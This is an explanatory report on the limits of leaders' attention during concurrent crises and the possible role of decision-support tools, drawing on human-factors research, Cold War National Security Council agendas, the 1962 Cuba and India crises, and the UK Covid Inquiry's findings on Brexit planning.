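# How many crises can a leader follow at once, and do decision-support tools help?

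## What it means to follow several crises at once

A head of government, minister, military commander or emergency director sometimes has to make decisions about two or more urgent, high-stakes situations in the same period. Historians, psychologists, engineers and public inquiries have each studied part of this problem. Across this work, they ask how many crises one person can follow before decisions become slower or worse, and whether software that sorts reports, summarizes them or proposes plans raises that number.

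The US government faced a fairly mild case of several crises at once in the week of 11 to 17 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates the first failure to 11 November, when Microsoft 365 lost email and other office services around the world. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, led to a nationwide ground stop of more than four hours, the longest in 25 years. On 16 November, a software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions, and United Airlines also had an outage. On 17 November, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, lost an internal network that carries classified messages.

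President Trump knew of the ground stop within 30 minutes, according to officials cited in CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* (2026). In *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*, Gooding (2026) quotes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, as telling the hearing that every cabinet member with jurisdiction had taken part in the response. By 17 November the president was at a conference in Manila, where reporters asked him and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, about outages in Washington and New York (The Straits Times, *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’*, 2026).

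The number of crises depended on whether one attacker had caused all the failures, which nobody knew at first. If so, the government had a single very serious crisis with half a dozen sites. If not, it had several unrelated faults, most of them for companies rather than the president to handle. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told the House hearing that the outages were separate. He also traced the NSA's failure to repairs for a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and many organisations were making similar repairs at the time. When crises coincide, somebody often has to find out whether the problems are connected before anyone can say how many there are.

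### Crisis, awareness and overload

Scholars of crisis management commonly define a crisis by threat, urgency and uncertainty. *The Politics of Crisis Management* (2005), by Arjen Boin and colleagues, describes a situation in which leaders see a serious threat to something basic in their society and must make vital decisions under time pressure without knowing enough. The ground stop met this definition for a few hours on a Friday, but the failure of Apple's App Store on 17 November did not.

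Tracking a crisis means knowing its current state, what that state means and what is likely to come next, well enough to decide in time. This is close to what human-factors engineers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition, from 1988, divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. For the ground stop, the first level would be knowing which links had failed and how many aircraft were in the air. The second would be understanding that those aircraft could land safely but no others should take off, and the third would be foreseeing that crews and planes would be in the wrong cities by morning. A minister who has accurate figures may have reached only the first level.

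A fair amount of evidence supports Endsley's concept. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a review in which she found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance, in fields that include military operations and aviation. The same volume says that a team has adequate awareness only if each member knows what that member's own job requires. This matters a good deal in a crisis room, the place and staff through which reports reach decision-makers and orders leave, because a crucial fact known to someone else in the building does not help if the person who must decide has not heard it.

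Overload is the point at which added information or demands make decisions slower or worse. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review for designers of military simulations, lists four ways people respond to overload: they do everything less well, attend to fewer things, put tasks in a queue, or drop everything and walk away. Queuing works for ordinary paperwork, but a crisis keeps changing while it waits, so an official who returns to it after a day has to rebuild an understanding of it as well as make the decision.

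### Simon on attention

In his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to a neighbour's pair of rabbits. As rabbits multiply, lettuce runs short, and someone has to decide which rabbits eat. Most of the cost of a report is the value of its reader's time, and Simon suggested that his friends include their reading hours when working out what their newspaper cost them.

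Simon proposed a test that is important for anyone who designs a crisis room, and Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reproduces it with other long extracts from his work. A computer or a new office reduces the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it produces, or in his words, "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A new dashboard added to the old briefings fails this test, however good its contents are. By Simon's argument, an information system for managers should aim to cut the time they spend receiving information rather than to supply all the information they need.

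Simon thought people had common-sense defences against overload, and he quoted his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. The rule works because it gives people time to think. Urgent decisions don't allow that time, which is one reason to doubt that habits that work for a leader in a busy normal week will also work in a week with three emergencies.

### Seven items, four items, four dots

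Popular accounts of mental capacity tend to quote a few laboratory numbers. The oldest comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a list of digits, letters or words and immediately repeated it. They generally managed about seven items. Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), argued that this figure overstates capacity, because people silently rehearse a list and group its items. In experiments that prevented both, the limit fell to about four.

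The third number is how many moving objects a person can track by eye. In *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets* (1988), Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm showed people a screen of identical shapes, flashed a few to mark them as targets, and then set all the shapes moving at random. Viewers could track about four or five targets. In *How Many Objects Can You Track?* (2007), George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri found that the limit depended on speed. People could follow as many as eight objects if these moved slowly enough, but only one if it moved very fast.

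The limits found in these experiments apply to items, and what counts as an item depends on what a person already knows, so they are not evidence that a leader can follow four crises, or seven. Miller described a colleague who learned to recode strings of ones and zeros into larger units and could then repeat forty of them without a mistake. William Chase and Simon found much the same in chess players in 1973. After a five-second look at a position from a real game, a master could replace about sixteen pieces and a beginner about four, but when the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. An experienced official may similarly recognize a "bank run" or "river flood" as one familiar pattern, while a newcomer sees thirty separate facts.

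However, a crisis is a changing set of linked problems, and even a small one can exceed any of these limits by itself. The National Research Council describes a tank platoon leader in a single short engagement on a hillside. By the time a third enemy tank appears, he has ten tasks, including assessing damage to his own tank, turning the turret and resetting a failed radio. He cannot do them all at once, and if he spends a moment too long on the radio, the third tank may kill him.

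Practice helps only to a limited extent. A skilled tank crew member can carry out ten or more tasks more or less together while holding a conversation, because long training has made many of them automatic. But the experiments on this kind of automaticity used tasks that people practised in a consistent form, and crises seldom repeat themselves so closely. Switching between very different tasks also often hurts performance, even after some practice. The number of crises a person could follow therefore rises with expertise and falls with complexity, but no one has a formula for estimating it from the number of digits a person can remember. At most, the laboratory work makes it plausible that the number is small and falls as events speed up.

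### The rule of five

Emergency managers use the term "span of control" for the number of subordinates, rather than crises, that one supervisor can manage effectively during an incident. *Manageable Span of Control*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), puts the optimum at five, but describes this as a guideline and notes that effective management may need very different ratios.

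The rule belongs to the Incident Command System, the standard American scheme for organising an emergency response. A group of fire agencies in Southern California known as FIRESCOPE developed that scheme, at first for wildfires, as *The History of the Incident Command System* relates. The number itself has older relatives. General Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921) that the average brain could handle between three and six other brains, which was a soldier's observation and no more than that. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas supplied some arithmetic. He counted a supervisor's dealings with each subordinate, alone and in every possible grouping, together with the subordinates' dealings with one another, and for *n* subordinates arrived at

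*n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1)

possible relationships. Five subordinates give 100 and six give 222. The jump is striking, but the formula counts relationships that could exist. It does not measure how many a real supervisor has to think about, and it cannot show that 100 is bearable and 222 is not.

It is unclear whether FIRESCOPE took its figure of five from this tradition. *Introduction to the Incident Command System* justifies it with a "basic management axiom" and the statement that experience has shown a workable span of three to seven, with five the best. Long experience of fires is worth something, and a rule that is easy to remember is useful in an emergency, but this is far from a measurement. Simon had attacked the general principle decades earlier, in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), because narrow spans require more layers and management writers of the day also advised keeping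 layers few. Directing 125 fire crews takes three layers of supervisors if each has five subordinates but two if each has twelve, so with the wider span a message from the fire line passes through one fewer supervisor.

### From running to supervising

According to FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, a supervisor whose span has become unmanageable can delegate by appointing subordinate supervisors or redistributing people among them. A president leaves work such as restarting an air traffic network to others, so the question at that level is how many people running crises a president can supervise. Engineers ask the same question about robots and drones, and call the number fan-out.

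A leader should be able to supervise more crises than they can manage directly, since they can leave most of Endsley's first level, perception, to others and concentrate on what events mean and what comes next. But the leader then depends on what subordinates choose to report, and a subordinate who has misread the situation will pass on that misreading. Delegation also works best when the crises are independent. If two of them need the same helicopters, money or minister, the one person with authority over both has to resolve the conflict, probably at a bad moment. As Rubio's two posts in November 2026 show, matters that go to separate offices on an organisation chart may end up with the same person.

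### Triage, summary and plan

Decision-support tools are software or displays that help a person decide but leave the decision to that person. Three kinds matter for concurrent crises, and a ground stop can illustrate each. A triage tool ranks or flags incoming items by urgency. It might move an aircraft short of fuel to the top of a controller's list. A summarisation tool condenses many reports into a short text, such as one page for the transport secretary based on messages from 200 airports. A planning tool produces a course of action, meaning a worked-out option with its resources and timing, such as an order in which to reopen the airports.

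All three meet Simon's test in principle, since each takes in more information than it puts out, but how much attention they save depends on what the reader then leaves unread. A transport secretary who reads the page and then goes through the 200 messages to check it saves nothing. Reading only the page means accepting the software's selection of what matters.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or alarms without enough checking. A person with this bias may act on a false alarm that other evidence contradicts, or overlook a real emergency because no alarm sounded.

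A decision-support tool saves attention largely because people no longer check some things themselves. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether anyone would notice, both of which should be tested by experiment.

### Who the evidence is about

No known experiment has counted the crises that a head of government can handle, and such an experiment is probably impossible. The evidence on people at that level comes from the agendas of the US National Security Council during the Cold War and a public inquiry into the British government's handling of the pandemic. This evidence concerns the right people, but nobody assigned crises to them at random, and a record of what came up at a meeting is a poor guide to what those present understood.

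The controlled evidence comes from people working at lower levels than a leader. They include operators supervising several simulated vehicles, people commanding simulated warships and firefighting crews, emergency call-takers in Copenhagen and US Air Force personnel comparing plans. Researchers could vary the load or the tool and measure the effects, often to the second. The subjects mostly had one kind of task and a clear standard of success, and they could usually ignore the press, the legislature and the next election.

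## What crises did to the agenda of the US National Security Council, 1947 to 1993

The best quantitative evidence about top leaders comes from lists of what they met to discuss. Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to bring the president together with the secretaries of state and defense and a few other senior officials, and the topics of its formal meetings are now public for the entire Cold War. Neil Snyder (2025), a US Army colonel and political scientist at the Army War College, used these topics to test whether crises push other business off the agenda. He concluded that they do, and called the problem the tyranny of the president's inbox. His tables support a weaker version of that claim, and also contain a figure on concurrent crises that he does not highlight.

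### A thousand meetings

The data cover 1,010 formal meetings between September 1947 and January 1993, under nine presidents from Harry Truman to George H. W. Bush. These meetings had 2,738 agenda items, an average of 2.7 each, with a range from one to eleven. Snyder identified the items that concerned a crisis by using the International Crisis Behavior data set, an independent catalogue of crises between states. It lists 292 crises for the period, of which 47 directly involved the United States. He gave each crisis a few keywords, and a program searched for these among the topics of every meeting held during the crisis. For the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949, the keywords were "Berlin", "Germany", "Soviet" and "USSR".

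At least one crisis was under way on about 90 percent of days during the Cold War, and an average of 2.3 were under way on days when the council met. The council met about once every 17 days whether or not there was a crisis, so it did not hold extra formal meetings to deal with crises. The table gives the main results from Snyder.

| Type of meeting | Meetings | Crisis items per meeting | Other items per meeting | All items per meeting |
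|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis under way and on the agenda | 236 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Crisis under way but not on the agenda | 665 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| No crisis under way | 109 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Only 236 of the 901 meetings during crises, or 26 percent, covered a current crisis. The article's text rounds this share to a third, and its abstract calls current crises "very likely to be discussed". Five in six of the crises did not directly involve the United States, and presidents could safely leave many of those to an ambassador or a desk officer, so the low share does not mean that presidents were negligent.

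The 236 meetings with a crisis on the agenda had 277 crisis items between them, so at most 41 had two or more. That is about 4 percent of all the meetings in the data. Although two or three crises were usually under way somewhere, the council in formal session nearly always took up one of them or none. This suggests that it mostly dealt with concurrent crises one at a time. The pattern reflects how officials arranged meetings and is not evidence of a limit on what a president can follow, since a president who discusses Berlin one Thursday and Palestine the next may be tracking both well.

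Meetings that took up a crisis averaged 2.2 other items, compared with 2.6 for meetings that could have taken one up but did not. That gap is unlikely to have arisen by chance, and it suggests that crises displaced other business. However, meetings in quiet periods also averaged 2.2 other items, so that comparison shows no displacement. When the council took up a crisis, the total number of items also rose, to 3.4. The council seems mostly to have added the crisis to its agenda and slightly shortened the rest.

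### What the regression adds

Simple averages can mislead because presidents ran the council so differently. Dwight Eisenhower averaged 3.5 agenda items per meeting over 354 meetings, while Richard Nixon averaged 1.1 over 88. If one president had both longer agendas and more crises than another, a comparison across all meetings would mistake his habits for an effect of the crises.

Snyder dealt with this through regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same. His fullest model of the non-crisis items at a meeting amounts to this:

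non-crisis items = usual level for this president + adjustment for year in office − 0.600 × *C* − 0.007 × *N* + other factors

Here *C* is 1 if the meeting took up a current crisis and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the number of crises under way. The other factors include the president's approval rating, whether the country was at war, unemployment and which party controlled Congress. Because every president has his own usual level, the model in effect compares each president's crisis meetings with his other meetings.

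The estimate for *C* means that a meeting that took up a crisis had 0.6 fewer other items than otherwise expected. The standard error of 0.136 implies a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.9. Over the 236 such meetings, the estimate amounts to roughly 141 fewer items. Those meetings had 516 non-crisis items, so they would have had about 657 without the effect. The loss is around a fifth, or three items a year over 45 years.

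The estimate for *N* is practically zero, so more crises in the world were not by themselves associated with fewer other items on the Council's agenda. The number of other items fell only at meetings where a crisis was on the agenda.

In *Tyranny of the Inbox*, an interview for an Army War College podcast, Snyder (2026) described "a massive drop off across everything that's noncrisis". That is too strong, because the number of non-crisis items fell by only about a fifth, and at fewer than a quarter of the council's meetings. The model also accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the number of non-crisis items across meetings.

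The article's text contains two errors that could mislead a reader who skips the tables. It gives 3.4 as the number of crisis-related items at a meeting that took up a crisis, but that is the number of all items, of which 1.2 were crisis items. The same sentence gives 2.6 "crisis-related topics" for meetings that discussed no crisis, which cannot be right.

The other slip is in the account of a separate model, which predicts the number of crisis items. Each additional crisis under way is associated with 0.102 more crisis items per meeting, which Snyder describes as an increase of about 10 percent. But the coefficient in this kind of model is a number of items, and an average meeting had only about 0.27 crisis items, so the increase is more than a third. The effect is still small in practice, since by this estimate ten more crises would add only about one crisis item to a meeting.

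### Items that come back, and items that never appear

The figure of 141 lost items is right only if items that missed one meeting never came up at a later one. If officials moved a trade policy discussion from a crisis meeting to the next ordinary one, the crisis meeting would have one item fewer and the ordinary meeting one more. The regression would then show displacement even though the council had skipped nothing. A delay can still do harm, as the British government found after Brexit work displaced some of its pandemic planning, but the NSC data do not show how long anything waited. In the 2026 interview, Snyder mentioned a separate look at the directives presidents issue through the NSC. It gave "some evidence" that guidance on certain topics fell away after a crisis, which would be closer to a real loss.

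Counting agenda items is also a crude way to measure attention, because an item counts as one whether the president spent three hours on it or five minutes. Snyder considered using the length of discussions but reasonably decided against it, because a short discussion may only mean that everyone agreed.

Presidents missed some of the council's formal meetings, although the article describes them as chairing these personally. According to the official *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997*, Truman disliked having Congress decide who should advise him, and after attending the first meeting he went to only 10 of the next 55. He went to nearly all of them after the Korean War began. Eisenhower chaired 329 of his 366. By these counts, close to 90 meetings under the two men took place without a president.

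Much of the business that reached presidents was handled outside formal council meetings. John F. Kennedy preferred ad hoc groups, Lyndon Johnson relied on his Tuesday lunches with a few advisers, and Nixon liked to read long papers from Henry Kissinger's staff. The data include none of this, so the results depend heavily on the presidents who used the formal council most. Truman and Eisenhower account for 63 percent of all agenda items. For a president like Nixon, whose meetings usually had a single topic, displacement is almost automatic, because a meeting he called about a crisis was never going to include other items.

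The keywords can make displacement look larger or smaller than it was. A word as broad as "USSR" will match many items about trade or intelligence that had nothing to do with the crisis. Each false match creates some apparent displacement, because the program marks the meeting as a crisis meeting and removes one item from the non-crisis count. But a long agenda has more chances to match a keyword than a short one, which tends to hide displacement. It is hard to say which error is larger.

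Other labels are too vague to match to a particular crisis. In *NSC Meetings*, a government list of the topics at Truman's 128 meetings, the words "Far East" appear in the entries for all 23 meetings from 24 January to 12 September 1951. None of those entries mentions "Korea", although American troops were fighting there the whole time. Those meetings count as attention to the Korean War only if "Far East" was one of the keywords used for the war.

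Snyder reran his analysis in several ways, for example with only the crises that involved the United States, NATO or the Soviet Union, and reports that the main results held. These checks make it less likely that irrelevant foreign crises produced the pattern, but they do not address items that the program misclassified.

### Politics on the agenda

Domestic politics also affects which crises a president takes up. In the model of crisis items, meetings had about 0.4 more of these items when the president's party controlled both houses of Congress, which is as large as the estimated effect of four additional crises. Snyder's explanation is that a president who acts on a crisis may have to win over or resist Congress, which is easier when the president's party controls it.

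The explanation is plausible, but the estimate depends on only two presidents. Because the model compares each president with himself, it can estimate the effect of controlling Congress only from presidents who served both with and without that control. Of these nine, only Truman and Eisenhower did. Truman's party regained Congress in January 1949, little more than a year before the Korean War. The estimate could easily reflect the effects of that war, or of the two men themselves, rather than of party control.

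*Presidential attentiveness to international crises* (Snyder, 2024), an earlier study of the same agendas, found that presidents were less likely to take up crises after the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits how long they can keep forces in combat without congressional approval. It also found that presidents paid more attention to crises when their approval ratings were low. Low approval has no clear effect in the 2025 model, so that result seems to depend on how one sets up the analysis. But if political advantage influences the choice of topics at all, a crisis's absence from the agenda doesn't show that the president was too busy to consider it.

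### Berlin, 1948 and 1949

The Berlin blockade shows how these problems combine. The Soviet Union cut off the western part of the city on 24 June 1948, and General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, began supplying it by air without waiting for instructions. Four days later the secretaries of state and defense gave Truman three options: withdraw, continue the airlift or prepare for war. He chose to stay. The NSC held its first formal meeting on the crisis on 1 July, so the meeting where Truman made the most important decision of the first week is not in the data.

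During the eleven months of the blockade the council met 25 times. Snyder counts 16 of those meetings as sessions on Berlin, which he takes as a sign of remarkable and sustained focus. His four keywords match the topics of 16 meetings in *NSC Meetings*, but only ten of those list "Berlin". The other six list just "Germany" or "USSR". Some of the six surely concerned the blockade. The meeting on 22 July 1948, a month after the roads closed, had Germany as its only topic. The link is much less clear for 22 March 1949, when the topics were Korea, Turkey, the USSR and intelligence. None of the eight meetings from January 1949 to the end of the blockade in May lists Berlin by name.

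China, where the communists were winning a civil war, was also on the agenda at ten of the 25 meetings, and Palestine or Jerusalem at three. Four meetings had both Berlin and China on the agenda, including the one on 16 December 1948, when the eight topics also included Greece, Turkey and the Japanese economy. As far as the list can show, the council followed several crises at once and gave each one part of a crowded meeting.

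Truman missed at least 15 of the 25 meetings, since all of them fall within the period when he attended only 10 of 55. Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the Army, later complained that the president had not given Berlin "his fullest attention", and blamed the election campaign rather than China or Palestine. Even so, Truman avoided a war, kept the city supplied and won the election. The case suggests that a leader who gives a crisis less attention than his generals would like will not necessarily handle it badly.

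### October 1962

*John F. Kennedy's Forgotten Crisis* (The Diplomat, 2015) reports that the briefing book McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, opened on the morning of 16 October 1962 held one urgent memo about Soviet missiles in Cuba and another about the fighting between China and India in the Himalayas. Four days later China launched a major offensive.

The second crisis does not appear on the formal agenda at the time. The government list for Kennedy's presidency, *NSC Meetings*, shows that the council met on 20, 21 and 22 October, each time on Cuba alone, and did not meet again until January. India first appears in May 1963. Judged by the NSC data, the president gave all his attention to one crisis and none to the other. The records of lower-level officials suggest that this is roughly right about Kennedy, but that his government paid attention to both crises.

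John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who was ambassador in Delhi, ran much of the American response. Riedel's *JFK's Overshadowed Crisis* quotes his diary, in which he complained of having "a considerable war on my hands without a single telegram" for a week. In The Harvard Crimson's *Galbraith* (1963), he recalled being "thoroughly swamped with decisions" and said he would probably not have had time to consult Washington about many of them anyway. He ranked India's requests for weapons, persuaded its generals to move troops from the Pakistani border, and had to judge whether some slightly rusty ammunition was safe to use. He also worried that Pakistan might join the Chinese attack, so he had two connected crises of his own.

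This is Galbraith's version, and he enjoyed the role. Other records show more activity in Washington. Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, was "essentially in charge of all other White House foreign policy matters" during the missile crisis, according to Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen in The Tech's *In Memory of Carl Kaysen* (2010). Colleagues nicknamed him the vice president in charge of the rest of the world. The JFK Library's folder *India* contains telegrams between Kaysen and Galbraith that begin on 25 October. Two days later, as Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, the Department of State was preparing a telegram to its ambassador in Pakistan about a personal message from Kennedy to Pakistan's president. The telegram, which Kaysen had cleared, ranked the border war second only to Cuba. Galbraith himself told The Harvard Crimson that Washington had supported him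 well, and India received its first planeloads of supplies within a week of asking.

The government followed both crises by giving them to different people. This mostly worked, but conditions were favorable. Galbraith was a friend of Kennedy's and had a clear idea of what he would accept. He also knew the terrain, having toured northeastern India that summer. Sending weapons to India took little away from the confrontation over Cuba.

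The timing also helped. China paused for several weeks after its first victories, and by the time it attacked again, the Soviet Union had agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba. Only after that did Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, ask for a dozen squadrons of American fighters and two of bombers. Sending them would have meant war with China, a decision no ambassador could have made. Riedel notes that Kennedy never had to answer because China declared a ceasefire. If the request had arrived on 27 October, while the missile crisis was unresolved, delegation would have failed on the most important decision. Snyder says in his 2026 interview that committees of cabinet members and their deputies can keep many issues moving, but that the hardest decisions still have to pass through one president.

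### Do rivals exploit divided attention?

Galbraith thought the overlap was partly deliberate. Bevard (1963) reported in *Galbraith Discusses Sino-Indian War* that he told an audience the Chinese must have anticipated the Cuban crisis and hoped it would distract the United States. His evidence, that China withdrew almost as soon as the Soviet missiles left Cuba, is weak because the approach of winter in the Himalayas could explain the withdrawal equally well. In the same talk, he also gave a more direct cause for the invasion, India's effort to reassert its claims in Ladakh, a disputed border region. He said China had badly misjudged the American reaction, which was quick despite Cuba, so if China was trying to exploit a distracted president, it failed.

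Khrestin and Venable make a recent version of the argument in *How Revisionist States Turn Concurrency Into Strategic Advantage*, a 2026 essay for the George W. Bush Institute. They contend that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea each pursue their own aims and that, even without a coordinated plan, the combined demands use up Western attention faster than democratic governments can respond. They want permanent bodies that set priorities across concurrent crises, and a way for Congress to track the total load instead of treating each region separately.

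The mechanism is credible, and it fits the evidence that the NSC usually took up one crisis at a time. But the essay offers illustrations rather than measurements, and one illustration counts against the mechanism. According to the essay, Western governments stayed focused on sustaining Ukraine from late 2023 through 2025, even as conflict in the Middle East escalated. Showing an advantage would require a case in which a rival gained something that it would not have gained from an undistracted opponent. The crisis data that Snyder used might also make it possible to check whether states start more confrontations when their adversaries already have one.

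### Two crises in a classroom

*Testing the Strategic Simultaneity Conundrum*, by Grgić, Nanlohy and Byesyedina, describes a simulation at the University of Sydney in which a large class played the leaders of EU and NATO countries during simultaneous crises in Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait. After hearing from experts, the students had to negotiate over scarce resources. Many focused more on Taiwan than on Ukraine, even though they saw NATO and the EU as responsible mainly for Europe and the North Atlantic. They also showed little concern about nuclear escalation.

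How the students spent their time did not match what they considered their job, which can happen when a newer or more dramatic crisis arrives. But students who play a prime minister for a class have no voters, no intelligence service and no experience of the previous crisis. Finding out how much attention the second crisis took from the first would also require comparing them with students who faced only Ukraine.

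An exercise in Prague in November 2025 used a similar scenario with more experienced people. *Dual-Escalation Crisis Simulation* (Toman and Lee, 2026) describes a four-hour session with 73 players and observers, including diplomats and ministry officials, in which China imposed a quarantine on Taiwan while Russia threatened Eastern Europe. Both crises soon needed the same equipment, and the American team moved air defenses from Europe to Asia. The European teams lost much of their time to drafting joint statements, and the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of government, failed to agree on a communiqué about Taiwan. The Europeans' main difficulty was getting governments with different interests to agree, and software that helped each leader follow both crises would not have solved it.

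## Brexit planning and the pandemic in the British government, 2018 to 2020

A government can run short of attention before an emergency begins, because the same officials often prepare for different kinds of disaster. From 2018 the British government had to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, which might have meant queues at the ports and shortages of some medicines. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a fairly small Cabinet Office unit that also planned for pandemics, did much of this planning, known as Operation Yellowhammer. Britain eventually left with a deal on 31 January 2020, the day England confirmed its first two cases of Covid-19.

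The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, can compel ministers and officials to hand over documents and testify under oath. It therefore has much richer evidence than a list of agenda items, although witnesses had good reason to describe their own conduct favourably. Hallett's first report, *Module 1* (2024), examined what officials stopped doing while they prepared for a no-deal exit.

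### A board that stopped meeting

In October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. It centred on four mock meetings of COBR, the British government's committee and crisis room for national emergencies. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the overall finding that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic.

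Theresa May, then prime minister, told a committee of ministers in February 2017 that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee asked for a programme of work and never met again. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, made up of officials, took over the programme. Its tasks included planning how hospitals would choose between patients if they could not treat everyone, finding extra capacity in social care and drafting emergency legislation.

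At the board's meeting in November 2018, Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, said that no-deal planning had increased significantly and would continue. The chair reminded members that giving some work priority should not mean neglecting the rest, but with a fixed number of staff it usually does. The board did not meet for the next year. In January 2019 Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister, was told in a briefing that the secretariat had paused everything except no-deal preparations and a small number of essential activities.

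All four governments in the United Kingdom had pandemic work under way after Cygnus. The table shows what happened to it, according to Hallett.

| Government | What stopped | What remained unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The readiness board did not meet from November 2018 to November 2019 | 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons, as of June 2020 |
| Scotland | The Scottish board did not meet from November 2018 to June 2019 | 8 of 22 recommendations when the pandemic arrived |
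| Wales | Officials apparently waited for the UK board to update the national strategy | The Welsh board's work, with adult social care the greatest worry |
| Northern Ireland | Officials paused health and social care planning throughout 2019 | The same planning, which had not resumed by January 2020 |

A shortage of staff in one place can hold up work in another, as happened in Wales. Welsh officials had their own board, but they seem to have thought they should do nothing until the UK government updated its 2011 strategy, and the UK government's board was not meeting.

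### How much of the delay came from Brexit

The pandemic programme had problems before Yellowhammer. In August 2017 Hammond warned the national security adviser that the health department had not committed enough people to it. The programme missed its original deadline of early 2018, and in April 2018 two ministers set out a further 12 months of work. By January 2020 it was two years late. No-deal planning can plausibly explain much of the second year's delay, but not much of the first year's.

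Hallett similarly says that the board was not going to finish on time "whether Operation Yellowhammer intervened or not". She also blames a system in which officials responded to problems by writing more plans, and staff turnover so rapid that officials relearned the previous exercise's lessons each time. In Northern Ireland, an internal email of November 2019 described years of failure to invest in the civil contingencies branch, which Brexit work alone could not have caused.

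The Cabinet Office often moved people off other work to deal with emergencies, and Yellowhammer was an extreme example. Roger Hargreaves, who later ran the unit that supports COBR, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had led it to do so. Hammond said that when there were many emergencies, her staff had to set aside less urgent matters. Unlike those emergencies, a no-deal exit had a date. Britain was first due to leave on 29 March 2019, then on 12 April, then on 31 October and finally on 31 January 2020, and each time officials might have gone back to their other work, there was a new deadline. A pandemic has no date until it starts, so preparing for one is almost always treated as less urgent than preparing for an event with a deadline.

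The benefit of a finished programme is harder to judge. Cygnus dealt with influenza, and its participants did not practise stopping the spread of a virus. In February 2017 ministers had asked officials to consider whether non-essential workers should stay at home in a pandemic, but the board left this out of its work plan. If the board had met every month in 2019, Britain would probably have entered the pandemic with better plans for hospitals and care homes, but still without a rehearsed plan for mass testing or a lockdown. Officials did complete a draft emergency bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

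### Did Brexit planning help?

Dowden told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic. He said the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and could then move them to the pandemic response. Michael Gove, the minister who oversaw no-deal preparations from July 2019, agreed. Other evidence described better knowledge of supply chains, closer relations with industry and larger stocks of critical medicines.

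These benefits were real but mostly general. Someone who had spent 2019 learning how food reaches supermarkets was useful in March 2020, when people were clearing the shelves, but could not make up for a missing plan for social care. The number of recruits is also awkward for Dowden and Gove, since a government that had hired thousands of people might have spared a few to keep the readiness board going, though specialists in pandemic planning were presumably much scarcer than civil servants in general.

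Brexit work could therefore have both strengthened the response to the pandemic and weakened preparation for it. Hallett accepts that the work had benefits, but concludes that the system relied on stopping work on one possible emergency to concentrate on another. She sees "real limits" on the state's ability to cope with several complex emergencies at once. This displacement is stronger than the kind Snyder found on the agenda of the American council, because an official who moves to another team stops doing the old job altogether, while a meeting can nearly always cover one more item.

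### February 2020

Boris Johnson won a general election in December 2019, and he had a lot to do in February 2020.

| Date | Covid-19 | Other government business |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | England confirms its first two cases | Britain leaves the EU |
| 9 to 11 February | British cases reach eight | Storm Ciara causes floods; Johnson approves the high-speed railway HS2 |
| 13 February | Nine confirmed cases | Cabinet reshuffle; Sajid Javid resigns as chancellor |
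| 15 to 16 February | Still nine cases | Storm Dennis brings more severe flooding |
| 22 to 23 February | Italy seals off towns in the north; Britain reaches 13 cases | Recovery from the floods |
| 27 to 28 February | Britain finds its first infection caught at home | Publication of the British aims for trade talks with the EU |
| 2 March | Johnson chairs COBR on the virus for the first time | The trade talks open in Brussels |

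Some of the events on the prime minister's full calendar may have taken little of his attention. Johnson also left much of the response to the floods to others. He did not visit a flooded town until 8 March, and the leader of the opposition called him a part-time prime minister for failing to convene COBR about the storms. David Frost, an official, led the talks in Brussels. Johnson could not delegate the reshuffle, because only a prime minister can appoint a cabinet, and losing his chancellor four weeks before a budget must have taken a good deal of his time.

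The most striking gap began on 14 February, at the start of the school half-term holiday. Hugo Keith, the Inquiry's lead counsel, suggested to Martin Reynolds, who ran the prime minister's private office, that for ten days nobody emailed Johnson about the virus or put notes about it in his red box, the case of papers that a minister reads each evening. openDemocracy reported that Reynolds could not recall why, or whether the prime minister had had any urgent business in that period. Reynolds was "happy to accept" that it was half-term. Johnson has insisted that the government was working flat out.

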